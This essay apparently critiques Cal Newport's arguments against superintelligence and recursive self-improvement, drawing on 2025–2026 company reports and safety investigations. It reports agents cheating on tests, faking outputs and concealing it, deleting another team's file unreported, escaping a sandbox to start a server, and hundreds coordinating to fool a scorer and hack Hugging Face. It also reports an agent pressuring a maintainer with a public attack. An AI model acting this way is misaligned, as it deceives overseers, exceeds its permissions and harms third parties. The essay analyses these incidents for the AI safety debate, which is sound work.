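Newport says that almost all of his opponents fall back on recursive self-improvement when they have to name a method for reaching superintelligence. In this account, people build an AI slightly smarter than themselves, that AI builds a slightly smarter one, and the process speeds up. He calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because it lets his opponents avoid explaining how anyone would build the first such machine. He finds it in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025.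 His description is roughly fair to *AI 2027*, which names a few techniques but leaves most of the inventing to automated researchers.

It does not fit the interview as well. Newport's only evidence there is Yudkowsky's remark that people craft the technology for growing AI, "and then the technology grows the AI". The blogger dotterrer, in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, points out that Yudkowsky was describing ordinary training, which runs back-propagation on a great deal of data, not one AI designing another.

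Newport then argues that the loop could never start. He says a language model could produce code for an AI smarter than any that people can build only if it had seen many examples of such code in training. No examples exist, because people aren't smart enough to write them.

Newport's own explanation of language models shows the flaw in this argument. People write only a fairly short training program, and the ability comes from running it. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and then beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. None of its programmers could have played at that level or written down how to. Similarly, an AI trying to improve on itself would need to find a better way of training a mind, rather than write out a superior one line by line, and it could try its ideas and measure the results.

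The premise about training data is also false. As dotterrer writes, models learn patterns and relationships rather than just memorizing text, and with the right prompt they can produce something new. The November 2026 proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, and of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson discussed, confirm this, since models had no earlier proof of either to learn from. A defender of Newport could reply that a computer can check a proof but has no test for "smarter". Researchers do have partial tests, such as prediction error and scores on new problems, but a model can learn to do well on these without becoming more capable in general. Whether such tests are good enough to support a long chain of improvements is a serious question that only experiments can answer.

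Newport's other evidence was that AI coding had stalled. He cited an October 2025 post in which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya shared a chart of falling traffic to "vibe coding" tools, which write programs from plain-English requests, and called the category a joke. Dotterrer objected that the chart left out Codex and Claude Code, two of the most popular coding agents. Newport's own later reporting also weakened the claim. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (2026), he quoted a senior engineer and former AI skeptic who thought Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days.

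### The lawn

Newport's last point against the self-improvement loop was the scaling slowdown. If bigger models were no longer much better, companies could not reach a self-improving model just by building bigger ones. Dotterrer accepts most of what Newport observed but not the conclusion. He argues that a slowdown in one kind of AI might change when superintelligence arrives, but not whether anyone can build it. He is right about that, though he slightly overstates what Newport claimed. In the episode, Newport mostly talks about how far away superintelligence is, saying that nobody sees a reasonable path to it and that there are "a thousand steps" still to go.

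Klein had raised the slowdown with Yudkowsky, who replied that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took this to mean that only people who had worried early were entitled to an opinion. He answered that he was going to stand on the lawn, and listed his qualifications, including his MIT doctorate.

Steven and dotterrer both think Newport misunderstood Yudkowsky, who went on to say that he became worried in 2003, when nobody could train neural networks more than a few layers deep. On their reading, Yudkowsky meant that his worry never depended on language models, so a problem with language models cannot remove it. Newcomers who know only one kind of AI assume that its failure would rule out superintelligence. The rest of Yudkowsky's answer makes sense only if Steven and dotterrer are right. But it was a poor answer to Klein's question, which was why anyone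 should believe that superintelligence was likely, and Newport was entitled to complain that he still hadn't heard a reason.

### The philosopher's fallacy

Newport considers the case for superintelligence thin, and he tries to explain why many intelligent people believe it anyway. He starts with groups that formed in and around the technology industry in the early 2000s and tried to apply strict rationality to improving the world. They relied on expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability, so even an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention now. This led them to work out in detail what a rogue AI might do. Newport doesn't object to that work, and he calls Bostrom's book good philosophy. But in his view, ChatGPT made everything seem possible, and people who had been asking what would happen if superintelligence came began to assume that it would, without any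 new evidence.

Newport calls this the philosopher's fallacy: a thinker spends so long working out the consequences of an assumption that they start to treat it as fact. Newport imagines a bioethicist who reads *Jurassic Park*, spends 20 years calculating whether raptors could clear a 20-foot fence, and then names dinosaur control as the top concern in the field.

People do make this mistake, and detailed scenarios are especially likely to cause it. But the story conflicts with Yudkowsky's own account of his views. In a clip that Newport plays, Yudkowsky says he was already announcing "superintelligence is coming" in 2003, long before ChatGPT could have changed his "if" to "when". An early chapter of Bostrom's book compares several routes to superintelligence, including the detailed simulation of a human brain, so he did not simply assume it either.

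More importantly, pointing out the fallacy isn't enough to make Newport's case, because people can come to believe something for bad reasons and still be right. He first has to show that superintelligence is an unsupported assumption. For that he relies on the earlier steps of his argument, and the one about training data fails.

### When AI builds itself

The evidence on self-improvement has changed much since Newport's episode. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which includes internal data on how much of the company's work Claude already does. They say that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without people, has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

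By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The METR trial, in which developers using AI felt faster but worked more slowly, is a good reason to agree.

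Other measurements come closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

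Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Because the person had made a poor choice at each of these moments, a different suggestion had a good chance of being better. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test therefore gives some evidence that newer models have better judgment than older ones, but no evidence that they have better judgment than researchers.

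### Faster code, smarter AI?

Newport responded that month on his podcast, *Deep Questions*, in an episode chapter titled "Faster software development doesn't equal smarter AI". According to Summify's *Are We About to Lose Control of AI?*, he attributed Anthropic's numbers to better coding harnesses and to models tuned to work with them. He argued that the big advances in AI came from scientific ideas, such as back-propagation, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the discovery that larger models work better, and not from typing code faster. He also cited *Financial Times* data showing that iPhone app releases had risen since AI coding tools arrived, but the number of apps with substantial use had not.

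The app figures are weak evidence about research, because people have limited time for apps, however good the apps are. The distinction between code and ideas is a much better argument. Favaro and Clark accept that choosing problems is still a human strength, but they think ideas on the scale of the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. One of Newport's examples supports their view. OpenAI's scaling laws came out of many training runs, and an AI that runs experiments quickly could speed up that kind of work.

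The work that AI does not accelerate would limit how much the whole process speeds up. Favaro and Clark refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With 80% of the work done ten times faster, that is about 3.6. Even if the 80% took no time, the job would go only five times faster, because people would still do the rest at their old speed. Anthropic had already found that engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Faster coding also does not shorten the wait for large training runs to finish.

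The best evidence for what Newport said in June comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 it released *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

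A month later the company's chief seemed to contradict it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Some of the conflict is about definitions, since the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker condition than Anthropic's. Releases can also become more frequent while capabilities rise at the same rate. Where the two accounts do conflict, the October measurements deserve more weight than an executive's remark, although things may have changed in the meantime.

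OpenAI published its own account on November 11, and the programmer Willison (2026) joked that it was apparently "RSI day" there. The chart he singled out tracks the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. That spending shows heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much sooner discoveries arrive.

As dotterrer said in 2025, there is a feedback loop in AI development, but for now it depends on people. Newport was right that faster programming does not automatically make AI improve faster. But he was wrong to treat the whole idea of a loop as a trick for avoiding technical questions, because companies can now measure how much of the work their models do and how well they do it.

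### "We don't even know if they're possible"

In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Newport's first response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was fairly careful. He wrote that he did not believe agents built on language models could become superintelligent "on their own", because the models' abilities are more uneven and limited than OpenAI's press releases suggest.

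A day later he went further, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines, he wrote, and "we don't even know if they're possible". If they are, he argued, they are "many, many key technical innovations" away, and scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed self-improvement as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, did describe an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But Good had no machine that could write its own code, and Newport does not discuss in his essay the measurements that companies have published since.

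One reader thought even this conceded too much and sent Newport an argument that superintelligence is impossible, which Newport posted under the essay. It rests on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine working from fixed axioms would therefore sometimes need human help. But in the main argument, the reader defines a superintelligence as a machine that never errs and beats people at every problem, including deciding the truth of all logical statements. Yudkowsky's warning doesn't require such a machine, because one with blind spots in logic, which people may have too, could still be far better than people at science, persuasion and war.

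Newport's own uncertainty is more defensible than that, but it does not justify the term "fairy tale". If he does not know whether superintelligence is possible, he has to allow that it may be, and Steven's case for planning requires only a reasonable chance of it within 20 years. Newport would have to argue that the chance is very small. His statement that many innovations are still missing does not establish this, because the number of remaining steps can't be known if nobody knows how to build a superintelligence.

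## What misbehaving AI agents show, and what Newport wants done

Newport doubts that anyone is close to building a superintelligence, but he accepts that existing AI agents can do damage. In a November 2025 episode, he called them unpredictable rather than uncontrollable and gave the example of a travel-booking agent that might spend $10,000 on one plane ticket. He compared such agents to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back. The dog may wreck the television, though without malice, and the remedy is to be careful about giving it a weed whacker.

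### The server that nobody switched on

Newport was responding to an example Yudkowsky had given Ezra Klein, from a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent using o1 had to break into a server and find a hidden file. The testers had forgotten to start the server, so the agent got out of the part of the system where it was meant to work, started the server itself and retrieved the file directly. Nobody had told it to do this, and Yudkowsky took the episode as a sign that developers already can't control what they build.

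Newport relied on a Reddit discussion in which engineers had looked at the test more closely. Many online articles explain what to do when a server of this kind is down, so the model was probably continuing the text the way those articles do. He said it made no sense to describe this as an alien mind trying to escape because it was unhappy with its confinement. Yudkowsky did not describe it that way in the clips Newport played, though he did say that o1 "did not give up".

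Newport may well be right about where the technique came from, but he doesn't explain why the agent then took the file instead of going back to the puzzle. He also treats o1 as a pure word guesser and ignores its later training in reasoning, which rewards results.

The blogger dotterrer thinks the test refutes Newport's point. OpenAI's engineers had presumably tried hard to prevent this sort of shortcut, and it happened anyway, which is a failure of control whether or not the model wanted anything. Dotterrer borrows Yudkowsky's answer to Klein, that the useful question is how powerfully a system steers events. A chess engine, for example, steers the board toward winning positions even though it may have no wishes.

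The chess engine also shows the flaw in the dog analogy. An amateur can't predict a strong engine's next move but can predict who will win, so a system can be unpredictable in its details and very reliable in its direction. If agents were like the dog, their misbehavior would be scattered and mostly pointless, but if they were like the engine, it would converge on whatever their training or instructions reward.

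Newport returned to the subject in April 2026 with a podcast episode on whether AI models scheme, or hide their actions to get a result their developers don't want. Three months later, there was far more evidence on that question.

### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later invited in two outside researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety group.

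Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers July 7 to 13. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had a method that would have worked on every task, which made the later attack on Hugging Face unnecessary. But they wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, so they began a large joint effort to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

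This looks much more like the chess engine than the dog. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined in anyway. Newport could fairly object when METR writes about agents' motives and beliefs, since it infers these from the models' text. But anyone who avoids those words still has to explain why hundreds of separate runs worked toward the same result.

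The evidence on scheming is mixed. The agents did extensive research into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some faked output, all of it on a small scale. But the agents were almost always trying to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in the summary version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

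The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they took no payment apart from free use of its models.

### Newport's narrow class

Newport blames the people who ran the experiment. In his September 9 essay, he says the agents belong to a small and unusual class. They have hacking tools and information, and they call a model whose guardrails the developers have removed. They carry out the model's suggestions with few or no safety checks. They run unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days, while their control programs keep prompting the model for another idea. He contrasts them with the coding agents that millions of programmers use every day. By his account, OpenAI scanned tens of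 millions of records from these coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

By then Newport had replaced the weed whacker in his analogy with Gatling guns mounted on a pack of horses and let loose in Times Square. The next day he compared OpenAI's conduct to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate, hoping that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

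The charge of recklessness has good support. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. A reader of Newport's second essay objected that companies must test agents like these because rivals, criminals and governments will run them anyway. That is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't excuse doing so where they could reach another company's servers.

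Newport also concedes more than he seems to notice. He writes that the companies make their agents more autonomous partly by post-training the models "to suggest more aggressive actions". But in 2025 he said that the model only guesses words and that the rest is ordinary code. If post-training can make one model more aggressive than another, then some of an agent's danger comes from the model. OpenAI itself called the prototype its "highly-persistent internal model".

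### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Tests of agents doing more ordinary work show whether the problem is confined to Newport's class. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent used no hacking tools, and an office worker could have done the same.

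In the December 2026 results, the share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. These percentages don't carry over to everyday use, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all faced the same scenarios and much of the difference therefore probably comes from how their developers trained them.

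Agents have also misbehaved in coding, Newport's main example of safe use. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal it. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and did not consider any of the figures reliable.

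The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating did cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. Newport could place these results in his class because they came from hacking tests. When asked afterward, the models said that what they had done was wrong less than half the time, though the institute acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules.

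At least one incident happened outside any company's laboratory. Anthropic (2026) recounts that an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent was unsupervised, as Newport's definition requires, but it needed only the ability to post text online to carry out the attack.

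So Newport's four properties better explain how much damage an agent can do than why it misbehaves. Removing the hacking tools and adding supervision would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. These changes would not stop a coding agent from faking a result or deleting a colleague's file. Gray Swan's figures do support Newport in one respect, because a gap that wide suggests developers can greatly reduce cheating if they try.

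### The doom-trolling dilemma

Three weeks before the break-in, Newport was attacking AI companies for warning about their products at all. *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, his guest essay published in *The New York Times* on June 17, called the practice "doom trolling." He was responding to a report on AI that builds itself, in which Anthropic raised the concern that people might lose control of such systems. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames, but that trucks were too important to slow down.

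Newport argues that if AI companies really believe their products may wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, every reasonable ethical system requires them to stop at once and to lobby with all their resources for others to stop too. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to raise their share price, recruit engineers or burden smaller competitors with regulation. He calls both positions monstrous.

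Newport cites Claude Mythos Preview as an example of possible insincerity. In April Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in June the company released a version with guardrails. Newport asks why it couldn't have added the guardrails in April. But in the meantime Anthropic had given selected organizations access so they could fix their software, as one would expect if the danger was real.

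A company can also escape the first half of the dilemma without being insincere. It may think that AI is dangerous, that rivals will build it regardless, and that the result will be a little safer with a cautious company among the leaders. Suppose its executives put the chance of catastrophe at 12% if they quit and 10% if they stay. By their estimates, quitting would increase the risk, so they should stay if actions are judged by their consequences. Anthropic argued roughly this in its report, favoring a slowdown if possible, but not while the least cautious developers went ahead at full speed.

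Newport anticipates this reply. He writes that when biotechnology companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied Congress and international bodies for limits rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. He concludes that the possibility of someone else doing wrong "doesn't give you the moral right to do something similar". The principle is respectable, but people who judge actions by their consequences reject it, so he can't claim that every reasonable ethical system supports him.

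A better objection to the companies' reasoning is that the two percentages are guesses by people who stand to gain from one answer, and every company in the race can make the same guess about itself. If they all do, their reasoning leads to the race that each of them regrets. The AI researcher David Krueger made a related point to Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca. He thinks that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but that they are scared of what they are building and want something to stop the race. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nothing can, and proposes restricting the supply of computer chips and the energy for data centers.

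Krueger's description combines the two motives that Newport treats as alternatives. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* had also considered the charge that the warnings were a business strategy. According to the article, some developers are terrified of their own work, while others race ahead regardless of the risks. A company employs both kinds of people, so there may be no single answer to whether it believes its own warnings.

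Commentators on Newport's essay disagreed even about whose side he was on. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) called the essay essential reading and praised him as one of the most clear-eyed voices in the debate. Edroso, in *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*, listed it among the counterattacks that AI's advocates were placing in the prestige press.

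The most useful criticism came from a reader of *Dear AI Companies*, Newport's newsletter summary of the argument. The reader thought the ethics looked simple only because Newport had left out money, and pointed to the oil companies of the 1970s, which knew their products were dangerous and worked hard to conceal it. Another reader replied that AI companies are doing the opposite by advertising the danger. That is a reason to be careful about punishing them for what they disclose. Newport suggests that their reports could be used against them in court, but a company's lawyers might then conclude that it should stop publishing them and continue the work.

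Newport's positive example, an OpenAI paper that compared AI to electric lighting, has the same problem. He praised it because nothing in it aroused his emotions, and wrote, "What a relief." But a paper's emotional effect has no bearing on whether it is true, and within a month OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Newport also wrote that the harm to the public's mental health had arguably outweighed all the good AI had done so far, but he gave no evidence of how large that harm was.

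### "AI could kill all humans"

Much of the doubt about sincerity disappeared in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right. Newport quotes him as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A company trying to raise its share price would be unlikely to have its own staff agree with a departing critic that it might cause human extinction.

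Newport was appalled, and in his title he accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. The accusation is inaccurate, because Hubinger was stating a fear. Newport also writes that the employees think they "likely can't prevent" the disaster, which is a much stronger claim than putting its chance at more than 10%. But his main complaint, which follows from his June argument, was that people who sincerely believe this were still going to work, when he thought any decent person would stop.

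Newport guessed that they didn't because of an ideology of technological salvation, a term he takes from the writer Adam Becker. On this view, leading figures at the companies expect superintelligence to redeem or destroy humanity, see themselves as its prophets, and will therefore tolerate a lot of damage on the way. In the next day's essay, Newport allowed that OpenAI's plans to sell shares might also have mattered. But he said that the more he talked to people connected with the companies, the more he thought futurist ideas drove the companies' irresponsible behavior. In June he had left open whether the companies meant what they said, but by September he mostly thought they did, and that this made them more dangerous.

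The ideology may explain why some people accept great risks, but the religious language doesn't show that their estimates are wrong. That language also describes the critics poorly. Coxon left Anthropic, and Yudkowsky wants the whole industry to stop, because both take the danger of superintelligence seriously.

### What he wants done

In June Newport's proposals were fairly modest. AI companies could already submit models to the government for a voluntary risk assessment before release, and Newport wanted to make this mandatory. He hoped lawsuits would force the companies to take responsibility for harm, as happened in March when a jury found Meta and Google liable for harms caused by their social media platforms. He also encouraged the public to answer dire reports with ridicule.

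By September he wanted the companies to stop developing his narrow class of agents altogether, and he called Gary Marcus's proposed boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products a good start. On September 24 he published an op-ed in *The New York Times*, *Dear Congress, Here's What You Should Ask AI Leaders*, the title given by the Hoover Institution's *Boomers, Burners, And Flying Cars With Cal Newport* (2026). He asked for a public fact-finding inquiry with three lines of questioning, which Newport (2026), in *It’s Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, summarizes:

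- Which specific systems are causing the problems, and how do the companies justify experimenting with them?
- What safety procedures do they follow? Why did OpenAI not stop after the first unauthorized attack, and why should it not face criminal liability?
- How far do apocalyptic beliefs influence what the companies build and how fast they build it?

The second line is the strongest, because it concerns records that Congress could demand, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. House Democrats had already begun asking similar questions. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The third line is the riskiest because, although motives matter in judging negligence, a hearing about executives' beliefs could easily become a debate about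 religion and leave the questions about safeguards unanswered.

These demands are similar to those of people whose predictions Newport rejects. METR also wants outsiders to investigate, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But METR wants to know what "motives" in the agents led to the misbehavior and how training produced them, while Newport is asking about the people in charge and their motives. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Newport instead expected the near future to look much like the attack, with "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

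These different reasons lead to different policies. Newport thinks the companies could drop the class of agents he objects to with almost no effect on their projected revenue, while continuing their other AI work. He is probably right about hacking tools and missing guardrails, which few customers need. Dropping long unsupervised work would probably reduce revenue more, because an agent that can finish a day's task alone is worth much more than one that needs constant checking. And if the tendency to cheat comes partly from training, a ban on one kind of agent would leave that tendency in the models everyone else uses, including people who connect them to their own tools.
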